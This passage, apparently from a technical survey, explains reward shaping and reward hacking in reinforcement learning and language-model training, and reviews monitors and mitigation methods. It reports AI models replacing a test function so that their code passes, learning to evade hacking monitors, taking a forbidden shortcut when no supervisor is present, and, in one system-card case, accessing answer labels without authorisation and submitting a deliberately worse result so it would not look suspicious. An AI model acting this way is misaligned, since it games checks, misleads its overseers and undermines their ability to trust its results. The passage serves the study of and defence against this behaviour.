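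Old value estimates can also keep the agent in the loop. In a two-state loop that no longer gives any reward, each state's estimated value depends mostly on the other's. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update lowers a state's estimate by only about 0.1 percent, so halving it takes roughly 700 updates per state. The designer can avoid this wait by returning to the last checkpoint before the true return fell and resuming training with a smaller bonus.

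#### Keeping the advice out of the reward

The fading method of Behboudian and colleagues avoids these leftover values. The agent learns its action values Q from the true reward alone. It separately learns A(s, a), the total future advice reward that it can expect after each action, and then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no influence after about C episodes. (The paper writes the formula with a minus sign because it stores the advice values as negative numbers.) Since the bonus never enters Q, the agent has nothing to unlearn when ξ reaches zero. It then converges to an optimal policy under the underlying algorithm's usual conditions, including enough exploration.

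In their four-cell grid, agents given the same misleading advice as before still found the best route. Agents given good advice learned faster than agents without advice, though only slightly in such an easy task. The improvement was clearer in the 20-by-20 grid and in balancing a pole on a cart.

The results depend on matching the schedule to the advice. In the four-cell grid, the best C was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice. Behboudian and colleagues found these values by trying several and keeping the best. A designer would need extra training runs to do the same, and would not use the advice at all if they already knew it was bad.

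### Letting the true return set the weights

Instead of choosing a schedule in advance, a program can learn how much of the bonus to use. Hu and colleagues give the shaping reward a separate weight z for each state and action:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + z(s, a)F(s, a)

Training then alternates between two levels, which is why they call it *bi-level optimisation*:

1. Update the policy to raise the return from R′, with the weights fixed.
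2. Run the new policy and measure its true return.
3. Estimate how a small change in the weights would have changed the policy, and through it the true return.
4. Change the weights in the direction that raises the true return.

If the bonus made an action more likely, and that action led to more true reward than usual, the bonus's weight goes up. Step 3 is the difficult part, because the weights affect the true return only through the policy's learning. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first gives the policy the weights as an extra input, so that it can react to them directly. The second differentiates through the latest policy update, and the third also tracks the effect of earlier updates.

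In the pole-balancing task with a helpful bonus, the average weight rose from 1 to 1.5 or 1.8 with the last two versions. The ordinary algorithm had failed in the harder test, which penalised the agent for making the pole more upright. All three versions learned negative weights in this test, which turned the penalty into a reward. With continuous actions, the first version kept the pole up for about 130 of 200 steps, and the other two for about 180.

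A penalty that is exactly backwards is fairly easy to correct, because a single negative weight reverses it. Hu and colleagues therefore also tried random shaping rewards between −1 and 1, and their best results were about 170 steps with continuous actions and 150 with discrete ones. In another test, the shaping reward was helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left, and separate weights for different states worked best. When the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, the agent learned faster with a single adjustable weight than with any of the three versions.

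They also tested simulated robots with a shaping reward for using little torque, which conflicts with moving quickly. In Hopper, the one-legged robot, two of the versions first reduced the torque and then raised it, and their final results were much better than those of the other methods.

This approach is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and it needs some true reward to learn from. If the agent never receives any, every change to the weights appears to have the same effect, so the weights stay the same. The pole-balancing task avoids this because an untrained agent soon drops the pole and receives −1.

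#### A second agent that places the bonuses

Hu and colleagues need a designer to supply a bonus. Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, instead train a second agent, the Shaper, to create one. The first agent, the Controller, does the task. At each state, the Shaper decides whether to switch shaping on and, if so, chooses a number aₜ. The Controller's shaping reward is

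aₜ − aₜ₋₁/γ

so the program takes back each number on the next step. With γ = 1, if the Shaper chooses 3, then 5, then 0, the Controller receives 3, 2 and −5, which add up to zero. This is close to potential-based shaping, and Mguni and colleagues prove that it leaves the Controller's optimal policies unchanged.

The Shaper receives the Controller's reward plus a bonus when the Controller visits unfamiliar states, minus a fixed penalty each time it switches shaping on. The penalty discourages shaping where it doesn't help. In one maze, a large area contained no reward at all. An ordinary novelty bonus drew the agent into it, while the Shaper learned not to add rewards there. In another maze, a nearby goal gave a reward of 0.5 and a distant one gave 1. The Controller at first went mostly to the nearby goal, then switched to the distant one as the Shaper placed rewards along the way.

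Mguni and colleagues also prove that, after some finite number of updates, the Controller's true return is at least as high as it would have been without the Shaper. The theorem doesn't specify that number, so learning could still be slower for an entire training run. Their convergence proof covers simple linear value estimates, but the experiments used neural networks. The switching cost also needs tuning for each environment. In a test grid, the method worked well only for costs between about 0.01 and 0.1.

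#### A limit on what exploration may cost

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, apply a similar idea to exploration bonuses. They would like the agent to collect as much true reward and bonus as possible, subject to one condition: its true return must equal the best attainable. Nobody knows the best attainable true return in advance, so they train a second policy on the true reward alone and use its return as an estimate. The first, mixed policy learns from

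(1 + α) × true reward + exploration bonus

After each round of training, the program updates α:

new α = α − β × (true return of the mixed policy − true return of the second policy)

where β sets the size of the update. If exploring has made the mixed policy worse at the task, the bracket is negative and α rises, which gives the true reward more weight. If the mixed policy is ahead, α falls and the bonus counts for more. To avoid collecting twice as much data, the method uses episodes from one policy to estimate the other's return, which is reasonable only while the two behave similarly.

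Chen and colleagues tested the method on 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per game. Averaged over the games, a run with an ordinary exploration bonus beat a run without one 49 percent of the time, while a run with the constrained bonus did so 65 percent of the time. The constrained method beat a bonus that faded linearly to zero in 59 percent of comparisons. The fading bonus did better than a fixed one, but a single schedule doesn't suit every game. In Carnival, the constrained method explored more towards the end of training, and its score jumped at the same time.

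In games where exploration is hard, the constrained method scored about the same as the best version of the ordinary bonus. Results with a different exploration bonus were less consistent, perhaps because the starting value of α and the update size suited the first bonus. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method could balance other shaping rewards too, but they tested only exploration bonuses. Enforcing the condition exactly would guarantee the best true return, but in practice the program enforces it only against the second policy, which may be poor.

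### Cancelling the bonus after a success

Another option is to let the agent keep its bonuses only when it fails the full task. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) does this for agents that follow written instructions in BabyAI, a collection of gridworlds. The agent receives a reward for an instruction such as "put the red ball next to the green key" only when it has finished, so *ELLA* adds a bonus λ for completing relevant smaller tasks, such as going to the red ball. The agent can receive the bonus for each smaller task only once per episode, so it gains nothing by repeating one.

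If the agent completes the whole instruction, the program subtracts the bonuses at the last step, adjusted for discounting, so every successful episode has the same return as it would without shaping. Failed episodes keep their bonuses, because otherwise an agent that had never succeeded would have nothing to learn from. Forbes and colleagues' agent had that problem when it lost its bonuses after every episode.

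The bonuses must be small enough that failing with all of them is worth less than succeeding slowly. Mirchandani and colleagues require

λ < γᴴ × r / N

where H is the time limit, r is the reward for succeeding at the last moment and N is the number of smaller tasks. In their simplest level, H is 128, N is 36 and r is 2, so at γ = 0.99 the bonus has to be below about 0.015. An immediate success is worth 20. Such a small bonus may not help much, but a designer who knows more about the task can raise the limit. If the best policy never needs more than 20 steps, and only 5 of the smaller tasks are available in any episode, λ can be as high as 2.8.

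The argument assumes that the best policy always succeeds. Suppose success is worth 10, and one policy succeeds half the time and collects no bonuses when it fails. Another policy succeeds 45 percent of the time and collects 2 in bonuses whenever it fails. Their true returns are 5 and 4.5, but their shaped returns are 5 and 5.6.

Agents trained with the method learned faster than an unshaped agent in most of the six tasks, including one where the agent had to find the right key to open a door. The method made no difference in a task where the smaller tasks were nearly as hard as the whole. In a task with more than 1.5 million possible instructions, the gain was marginal, because the same instruction rarely appeared twice and the program couldn't identify which smaller tasks were relevant. Each result comes from only three seeds. For every smaller task, the method also needed 15,000 pairs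 of positive and negative examples to recognise when the agent had completed it.

### Using tests to define success

A designer may find it easier to say what counts as good enough than to score every outcome. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke replace the reward function with two kinds of test, both applied to whole trajectories. *Pass-fail tests* define success, and *indicative tests* produce numbers that guide learning. These correspond roughly to the true reward and the shaping reward, respectively.

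For a simulated two-legged robot that has to run, the pass-fail tests require it to stay upright, keep its torso above a height of 1.2 and reach a speed of 8. The corresponding indicative tests measure posture, height and speed. The program compares pairs of trajectories by these rules, in order:

1. If both pass every pass-fail test, they are equally good.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more of these tests is better.
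3. If they pass the same number, the one that passes the harder test is better, judged by how often earlier trajectories passed.
4. If they are still tied, the program compares indicative results, starting with the measure that has improved least.

One neural network learns a return from these comparisons, and a second divides that return into rewards for individual steps. A standard algorithm then trains the agent on those rewards. A better indicative result can't make up for failing a pass-fail test, and once two trajectories pass every such test, a higher indicative score gives neither an advantage.

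Yu and colleagues compared the method with agents trained on the benchmark's handwritten rewards and found that it performed similarly or better in several robot tasks. In the running task, the agent trained on the handwritten reward stayed upright but did not keep its torso high enough, even though the reward gave more weight to height than to posture. The test-driven agent met both requirements and ran about as fast, but its movement was less steady.

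They prove that training never moves the policy further from passing all the tests, provided that the learned return is never lower for trajectories closer to passing. The comparison rules are only a plausible way to meet this condition. In the corridor, a designer might require the agent to arrive within 10 steps and use the number of steps towards the goal as the indicative test. Until some trajectory passes, the rules prefer the trajectory with the most steps towards the goal, so the agent could still learn to pace back and forth.

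### Refusing to learn from suspicious experience

The methods so far all need a true reward, or tests in its place, during training. *Modification-considering value learning* does without either. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, first train the agent on a set of experience that contains no reward hacking. From this it learns a reward model and value estimates, which together give its current estimate of any policy's return. After that, the program checks each new step of experience whose reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction:

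1. Copy the agent twice. Train one copy with the new step in its data and the other without it, for the same number of updates.
2. Run both copies and score them with the current reward model and value estimates.
3. Keep the new step if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high. Otherwise discard it and restart the episode.

In one gridworld, the agent has to push a box upwards, but pressing a faulty cell gives it +5. The copy that learns from this reward keeps returning to the cell and pushes the box down. This copy scores lower under the current value estimates, so the program discards the step. Checking the policy after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking, because by the time the policy changed, the value estimates had already changed to favour the new behaviour.

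Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the method earned a true return comparable to that of agents trained on the true reward, while the same algorithms without the check exploited the flaws. Part of this success came from the clean starting data, since freezing the reward model after the initial training worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In most experiments, the program could also run the two copies in the real environment. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

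Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimated returns are always within ε of the true ones, learning from an accepted step lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with ignoring it. This bound covers only a single step, so small losses could add up over many steps.

The method is a poor defence against a bad shaping reward, because the agent usually receives the bonus from the start. In the corridor, the clean data would already include +3 for each step towards the goal, so the reward model would learn to predict it, and the program would detect nothing unusual about the rewards for pacing. Opryshko and colleagues give the CoastRunners boat as an example of this limitation, and recommend combining their method with better reward design, such as potential-based shaping.

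### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | Use of the true reward | What else it needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a checkpoint | Scores each saved policy | Regular evaluation | The best saved policy, apart from noise in the scores |
| Fading the bonus | Part of the training reward | A schedule | The agent ends up training on the true reward, but may stay in a loop |
| Fading advice | The only source of the agent's action values | A schedule that suits the advice | Converges to an optimal policy if the underlying algorithm does |
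| Learned weights | Adjusts the weights | A bonus to start from and some true reward early on | None for the final policy |
| Second agent | Part of both agents' rewards | A tuned switching cost | Optimal policies unchanged |
| Constrained exploration | Compares two policies | A second policy | Only if the program can enforce the condition exactly |
| Cancelling after success | Identifies successful episodes | Labelled examples and a small enough bonus | Best policies unchanged if they always succeed |
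| Pass-fail tests | Replaced by the tests | Indicative tests | Depends on how well the learned return ranks trajectories |
| Rejecting experience | None | Clean starting data and extra computation | Limited loss per accepted step if the estimates are accurate |

The experiments mostly compare each method with simpler ones rather than with its closest alternatives. One exception is pole balancing, where Mguni and colleagues' second agent did better than Hu and colleagues' learned weights, even though Hu's method was given a handwritten bonus.

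Several of these methods also have settings that take extra training runs to tune. Choosing a checkpoint needs no such tuning and works alongside any other method, as long as the designer can calculate the true return, so it makes sense to do it even when the bonus seems safe.

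## How is the check made for language models?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each new token is an action. An episode is usually one response, and most of the reward comes at the end. Developers can plot two returns over training, as they would for any other agent. But no formula gives the true return of a helpful answer, so they usually have to plot a substitute for it.

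### Two ways to reward a response

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured their rise-and-fall curves in a version of RLHF. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks each response instead. It may compare the final answer with a known one, or run unit tests, which call the model's code with sample inputs and check the outputs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from preference models to verifiable rewards, which can sustain much longer training.

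| Role | Human preferences | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | How good the response really is for the person who asked | Whether the answer or program is correct |
| Training reward | The reward model's score, usually minus a penalty for moving away from the original model | The result of the check plus any bonuses |
| Shaping reward | No separate term, though the reward model may have learned to favour length or style | Bonuses for format, length or individual steps |
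| Second curve | Human ratings or another model's judgements | Hidden tests, new problems or a separate grader |

Training with automatic checks is closer to the corridor, because the developer writes the bonuses and can log them separately. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes three rewards for a model that learns to call software tools. A correctness reward between −3 and 3 measures how well the tool calls match the right ones. A format reward of 0 or 1 checks whether the parts of the response are in the required order. A length reward grows with the amount of reasoning and reaches its maximum of 1 at 512 words.

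If the three rewards have equal weights, a model that lengthens its reasoning from 128 words to 512 gains 0.75. That would offset a loss of an eighth of the correctness range, so the total could rise while the tool calls got worse. Plotting the three rewards separately would show this. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which trains models to answer factual questions, also uses three separate weighted channels, which reward correctness, format and individual sentences.

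### Paying for every step

A bonus for every step can add up without limit, unlike the length reward, which can add at most 1. A *process reward model* scores the steps of a solution, so the language model gets feedback before the final answer. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added these scores to a reward for correct answers while training a small model on mathematics problems.

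The model learned to write many short steps that did not help solve the problem. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. As its solutions grew longer, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. In the main experiments, a correct answer added 5 to the reward and the step scores had a weight of 1, so six empty steps with scores of 0.9 would have added more than a correct answer.

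The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always chooses its most likely next token.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers + a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% |
| Correct answers + process rewards | 11.16% |
| Correct answers + normalised process rewards, second epoch | 29.66% |
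| Correct answers + normalised process rewards, fifth epoch | 12.36% |
| Correct answers + clipped process rewards | 30.30% |
| Correct answers + process reward differences | 30.68% |
| Correct answers + clipped differences | 31.44% |

The figure for ordinary process rewards comes from the first epoch (one pass through the training data), because accuracy got much worse later. Normalised process rewards looked almost harmless after two epochs, so a developer who stopped checking then would have missed the later collapse.

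The clipped version replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. At η = 0.9, a step with a score of 0.98 earns 0 and a step with a score of 0.2 earns −0.7. Extra steps can then never raise the return, although the model can avoid penalties by writing fewer of them.

The difference-based version rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's. Suppose a solution has four steps and the first three score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. Their rewards become 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8, and the last step earns 0 because the answer check already covers it. The total is 0.9, which equals the first step's score and would stay the same however many steps followed.

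These differences cancel much as potential-based bonuses do, but the 1999 theorem doesn't cover them. The sum left after cancelling depends on the first step, which the model writes, whereas with potential-based shaping it depends only on the starting state. The training algorithm also credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, which for the second step is 0.6, its own score. Only the last step has no score of its own, so the model still has a small incentive to put off finishing. Clipping the scores first removes this incentive, which may be one reason the combination did best.

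The combination beat the plain correctness reward by less than one percentage point, so it mainly helped by preventing the collapse. Gao, Xu and colleagues found improvements over the plain reward on their other models too, with one exception, but they tested only models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

They also compared returns without any training, much like Knox's test with two trajectories. They padded correct solutions with nonsense or repetition, and the process reward model gave higher returns to those padded with nonsense or a repeated intermediate step than to the originals. A fixed penalty per step, a common remedy, did not reliably reverse this. Averaging scores over the length of the solution also failed when the last sentence was repeated enough times.

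### Potential-based bonuses for text

Several recent papers try to give language models step-by-step feedback with the guarantee of potential-based shaping. *TACO* (2026), a method for models that use tools, rewards the change in potential between two points in a task, where the potential is the outcome reward of a probe taken at each point. The paper calls its theorem a "soundness argument" rather than a guarantee for the whole method, partly because the probe only approximates a state's value and partly because of how the algorithm compares responses.

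*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is widely used with verifiable rewards. It generates several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a bonus is fully potential-based and γ is 1, its total is −Φ(prompt) for every response in the group, so subtracting the mean removes it. Such a bonus can guide learning only if the algorithm assigns different credit to different steps or tokens.

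*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for the quality of the reasoning as its potential and sets the prompt's potential to zero. The differences in potential then add up to the score of the finished response. The paper presents a theorem of policy invariance, but the guarantee fails here because the shaping reward cancels only if the final potential is zero, as Grześ showed. If two correct responses have quality scores of 0.3 and 0.8, the second gets 0.5 more reward. The developer may want that, and a small enough bonus won't make wrong answers worth more than correct ones, but the developer still has to check that the bonus is small enough.

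*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on a model's length predictions, to give feedback on individual tokens without directly rewarding short responses. It recommends keeping that model fixed during training because the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the potential changes. Devlin and Kudenko's result, however, allows a changing potential, provided the bonuses still cancel.

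#### Keeping the rewards apart inside the algorithm

GRPO can also hide the difference between a bonus and a success. Suppose a group has two responses, where one earns nothing and the other earns 1 for its format. After normalisation, the better response has an advantage of +1. If it also earned 1 for a correct answer, its advantage would still be +1.

*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them. The better response then has an advantage of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. In five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool calling, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format. The researchers plotted the two scores separately, so readers can see that better formatting did not hide worse tool calls.

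When each reward is normalised separately, a format bonus of 0.01 has the same spread as one of 1, so the developer can't limit a shaping bonus's influence by making it small. The developer has to apply a small weight after normalising instead.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the rewards within a response. Its method processes the response with and without the information that each check uses and gives more of that check's credit to tokens whose probabilities change. It learned faster and performed better than the comparison methods on database queries, tool calls and instructions with several constraints.

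### Length as a hidden bonus

Developers sometimes reward long reasoning and sometimes penalise it, which suggests that length is usually a means rather than an end. But long answers can also keep users waiting and cost money to compute. Under Knox and colleagues' money test, a penalty that matches the cost of the delay and computation belongs in the true reward.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a method that penalises length only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

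1 − α × sigmoid((length − mean length) / standard deviation)

where the *sigmoid* is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same prompt. At α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.9. One standard deviation longer, it earns 0.854, and one standard deviation shorter, 0.946.

Accuracy can fall even though no wrong answer can receive more reward than a correct one. If short answers are right 84 percent of the time, their average reward is 0.84 × 0.946 = 0.795. If long answers are right 90 percent of the time, theirs is 0.90 × 0.854 = 0.769. With the mean length held fixed, the model gains reward by switching to the less accurate style. Separate curves for accuracy and length would let the developer decide whether shorter answers are worth losing six percentage points of accuracy.

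In RLHF, a reward model may learn to favour length itself if people chose longer responses in the training comparisons, even though nobody wrote a length bonus. ODIN, a method that Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, tried to separate length from quality. Its reward model has one output for each, and training discourages the two outputs from being correlated. The language model then trains only on the quality output. Knox recommends the same separation, but here the reward model has to learn it from data in which length and quality are already mixed.

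### Changing the scale of the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested ODIN against their own method, *Preference As Reward* (PAR). "Shaping" has a different meaning here. PAR adds no bonus to a true reward but transforms the reward model's score r:

training reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, includes PAR among methods for handling length and warns that it uses "reward shaping" there in a narrower sense than elsewhere.

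A response that scores the same as the reference earns a reward of 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, one 5 points higher earns 0.993, and one 10 points higher earns 0.99995. The last 5 points add less than 0.01, so the model gains little from pursuing extreme scores, where Fu and colleagues found reward hacking more likely.

The transformation keeps the order of any two responses to the same prompt but can change which of two policies has the higher average reward. A policy that always scores 2 points above the reference has an average training reward of 0.88. A policy that scores 10 points above it half the time and equals it otherwise has an average of 0.75, even though its average raw score is higher. PAR is therefore not policy-invariant with respect to the reward model. The researchers intend this because they don't trust the reward model's highest scores.

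Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, for one epoch and evaluated it every tenth of an epoch. They plotted the reward model's score together with a win rate, which is how often another model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred Gemma2-2B's new responses to those it gave before reinforcement learning. In these paired learning curves, the win rate takes the place of the true reward.

With ordinary training, the reward model's score kept rising while the win rate fell. The same happened with ODIN and with four other methods, including clipping and normalising the scores. PAR finished with the highest win rate and was at least five percentage points ahead of its competitors on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instructions. But DeepSeek-V3 was the judge there too, so PAR could merely suit this judge.

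A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model also raised the win rate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that such a penalty worked much like stopping early, which could explain the improvement. Fu and colleagues think that training long enough with any of these methods will lead to reward hacking. PAR gives the developer more time to stop training, but the developer still needs the second curve to decide when.

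Baldo and colleagues instead change the reward during training. A language model regularly reads a sample of responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and a judge applies these penalties to every response. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. With the regularly updated penalties, training could continue longer and produced better results. Ibarz and colleagues' annotator similarly kept marking down an Atari agent's new tricks.

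### Hidden tests for code

Programming is convenient for experiments because a developer can run tests the model can't influence. *Steering RL Training*, an open benchmark, trains the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. A function called run_tests() checks the model's code, but the model can replace this function with its own version. The prompt gives the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it.

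The training reward comes from whichever version of run_tests() ends up in place, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Separately, the researchers run the full set of original tests. They count a response as reward hacking if it passes the model's own tests but fails the original ones.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its responses. In every run without an intervention, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, it hacked on about 79 percent of the evaluation problems, and in another 14 percent it solved the problem but still replaced the test function. Some runs later moved from these correct answers to pure hacking. This change did not show up in the training reward because both kinds of response passed.

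The researchers then added monitors that flagged suspected hacks. They either penalised flagged responses or left them out of training, which they call screening. The ground-truth monitor used the original tests, and the researchers flipped some of its labels to simulate less accurate monitors. Another monitor, a *probe*, used the model's internal activity to flag suspected hacks.

| Training | Monitor accuracy | Hacking after training |
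|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no monitor | – | 79% |
| No loophole | – | about 0% |
| Ground truth, penalty | 100% | about 0% |
| Ground truth, screening | 100% | 0.9% |
| Ground truth with flipped labels, penalty | 90% | 15% |
| Probe, penalty | 80% | 0% |

With screening, hacking gradually increased even though no successful hack contributed to learning. The model could still learn from correct answers that also replaced the test function, and such replacements became more common. With the penalty, hacking increased little or not at all.

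The probe did better than a more accurate monitor, possibly because it also detected early signs of hacking. The evidence for this is weak, since each condition had three runs and only one of the runs with the 90 percent monitor ended up hacking. Inaccurate monitors also penalised honest solutions, and the models trained with the least accurate penalties became worse at programming.

#### When the second score joins the training

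When a monitor's output is used as a penalty, the model trains on that output, so it is no longer just a second score. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that works well early in training may become ineffective later, as the model learns kinds of hacking that the monitor misses. Some examples of this also appeared in the work on the coding benchmark.

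Hu, Ward and colleagues instead let the model learn from flagged responses only through a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. The monitor's output is not part of the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for evading the monitor. Their paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), tested the method on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. In environments where penalties had taught models to hack undetected, the method reduced or stopped the hacking while keeping the improvement on the intended tasks. The monitors were simple, so it is not yet known how well the method works with those that large developers use.

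### Three scores for Wordle

Even a score the model never trains on can lead to the wrong verdict if it measures too little. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* trains a 0.5-billion-parameter model to play Wordle, in which the player guesses a secret word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere. The testbed records three scores: a flawed proxy based on the tiles, the share of games solved, and a graded score that is higher for faster solutions.

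The strongest hacking policy had a graded score of 0.207, down from 0.245 for the model it started from, because it took longer to solve its games. A developer who plotted only the share of games solved would have approved the policy, because that share rose from 53 percent to 64.5 percent.

The evidence comes from one training seed, and an earlier hacking policy passed the author's tests but failed when the author repeated them. The author also had to create the hackers by training the model to imitate a scripted player, because seven attempts to produce one through reinforcement learning failed. In one of these attempts, the proxy gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones, and the model solved 68 percent of its games, up from 57.5 percent. Exploiting that proxy earned only about 0.04 more than playing normally, so training barely favoured it.

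The next experiment summed the proxy over all turns instead of averaging it, so longer games earned more reward. Exploiting the proxy now earned about 1.2 more reward than solving the game quickly. The model collected extra tiles for part of training but had stopped by the final checkpoint. A flawed proxy and a large incentive therefore don't guarantee hacking, at least in a small model that already plays fairly well.

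### What developers report

AI companies publish some results from separate graders in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. According to Hu, Ward and colleagues, the cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 show that these models reward hack. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." A grader that measured only accuracy would have recorded a good, believable result. Anthropic could identify the problem because it also had a record of the model's reasoning.

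Developers can also track a tendency in a model's behaviour instead of a score. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They measured how much the model's behaviour depended on what it believed a grader would reward. On some coding and alignment tasks, this dependence grew during training.

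A curve of this kind shows that a behaviour is becoming more common, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Like logging each reward term separately, it is meant to help developers find the source of a bad habit so they can change that part of the training.

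### The second score is also a proxy

In the corridor, a falling true return means that the agent is doing worse. With language models, the second curve is usually another imperfect measurement. Write each score as the true quality plus an error:

training score = true quality + e₁
second score = true quality + e₂

The gap between them is e₁ − e₂. The true quality cancels out, so the gap measures only how much the two instruments disagree.

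A gap between the two scores can therefore appear even when responses improve, for example if the model adopts a style that users like but the judge scores lower. Responses can also get worse without a gap appearing. If the reward model and the judge both favour long answers, padding raises both scores. Two language models may well share such a bias because they learn from similar text, so a judge that works differently from the reward model is more informative. Hidden tests are a better choice for code, but they cover only some of the possible inputs.

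Judges also make mistakes about reward hacking itself. Suppose that a monitor labels 90 percent of responses correctly, whether or not they are hacks. If the real hacking rate is h, the monitor reports

0.9h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.1 + 0.8h

The monitor reports a hacking rate of 10 percent when there is no hacking and 73 percent when the real rate is 79 percent. A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. But if the model gradually learns hacks that the monitor misses, the error rates change, and the reported rate may fall while the real one rises.

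Measuring those error rates requires testing the monitor on responses with known labels. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines examples from several sources into one benchmark and tests detectors on sources they were not trained on. The question the monitor is asked also matters. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a judge rates from 0 to 10 how strongly a response exploits the evaluation. An honest but wrong program should get a low rating and still fail the hidden tests, so neither score can replace the other.

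Human ratings are often the most trusted score, but they are expensive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points between two checkpoints' win rates against a fixed model, developers need about 4,400 human comparisons per checkpoint, or 44,000 for ten checkpoints. This assumes win rates near 50 percent and the usual 5 percent significance level. Developers can save money by running an automatic judge at every checkpoint and asking people to rate only a few, especially those where the automatic scores disagree.

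The second score also becomes less reliable with repeated use. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a system can exploit an evaluator's mistakes when outputs are selected or prompts are changed, not just during training. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best judge score, or rewrites the prompt until that score rises, is also optimising for the judge's score. The final comparison therefore needs a third set of tests or ratings that was not used to make those choices.

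## What can the paired curves miss?

In a gridworld or a driving simulator, a designer can calculate the true return exactly, without relying on a judge. Both curves can still rise while the agent learns behaviour nobody wanted, because comparing the curves doesn't check whether the true reward, the test situations and the records are correct.

### An outcome the true reward leaves out

Knox and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward counts progress towards the destination but ignores the passengers' experience. The car may learn to accelerate sharply and jerkily. Suppose the true reward is −1 per minute, and harsh driving shortens a trip from 20 minutes to 18. The true return rises from −20 to −18, and a shaping bonus for speed would rise too, so both curves would go up. But if the passengers dislike the harsh ride as much as five extra minutes of travel, a return that included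 comfort would fall from −20 to −23.

A true reward can also count an outcome twice. For example, penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover damage to the car, so together they may give that damage too much weight.

Official measures of driving can leave out even more. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel between disengagements, the moments when the system switches off or a safety driver takes over. This figure covers two of the eight attributes that Knox and colleagues list as important in driving. A cautious safety driver also lowers the figure by taking over often, even if this prevents collisions.

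The size of such an omission can be measured only against a more complete score. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses gridworlds that have one. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a forbidden shortcut, which the observed reward penalises only when a supervisor is present and a hidden score always penalises. The agents averaged 25.8 on the observed reward and 12.3 on the hidden score. If the penalty is 30 points, as in the original gridworld, the gap implies that they took the shortcut unpunished in 45 percent of episodes.

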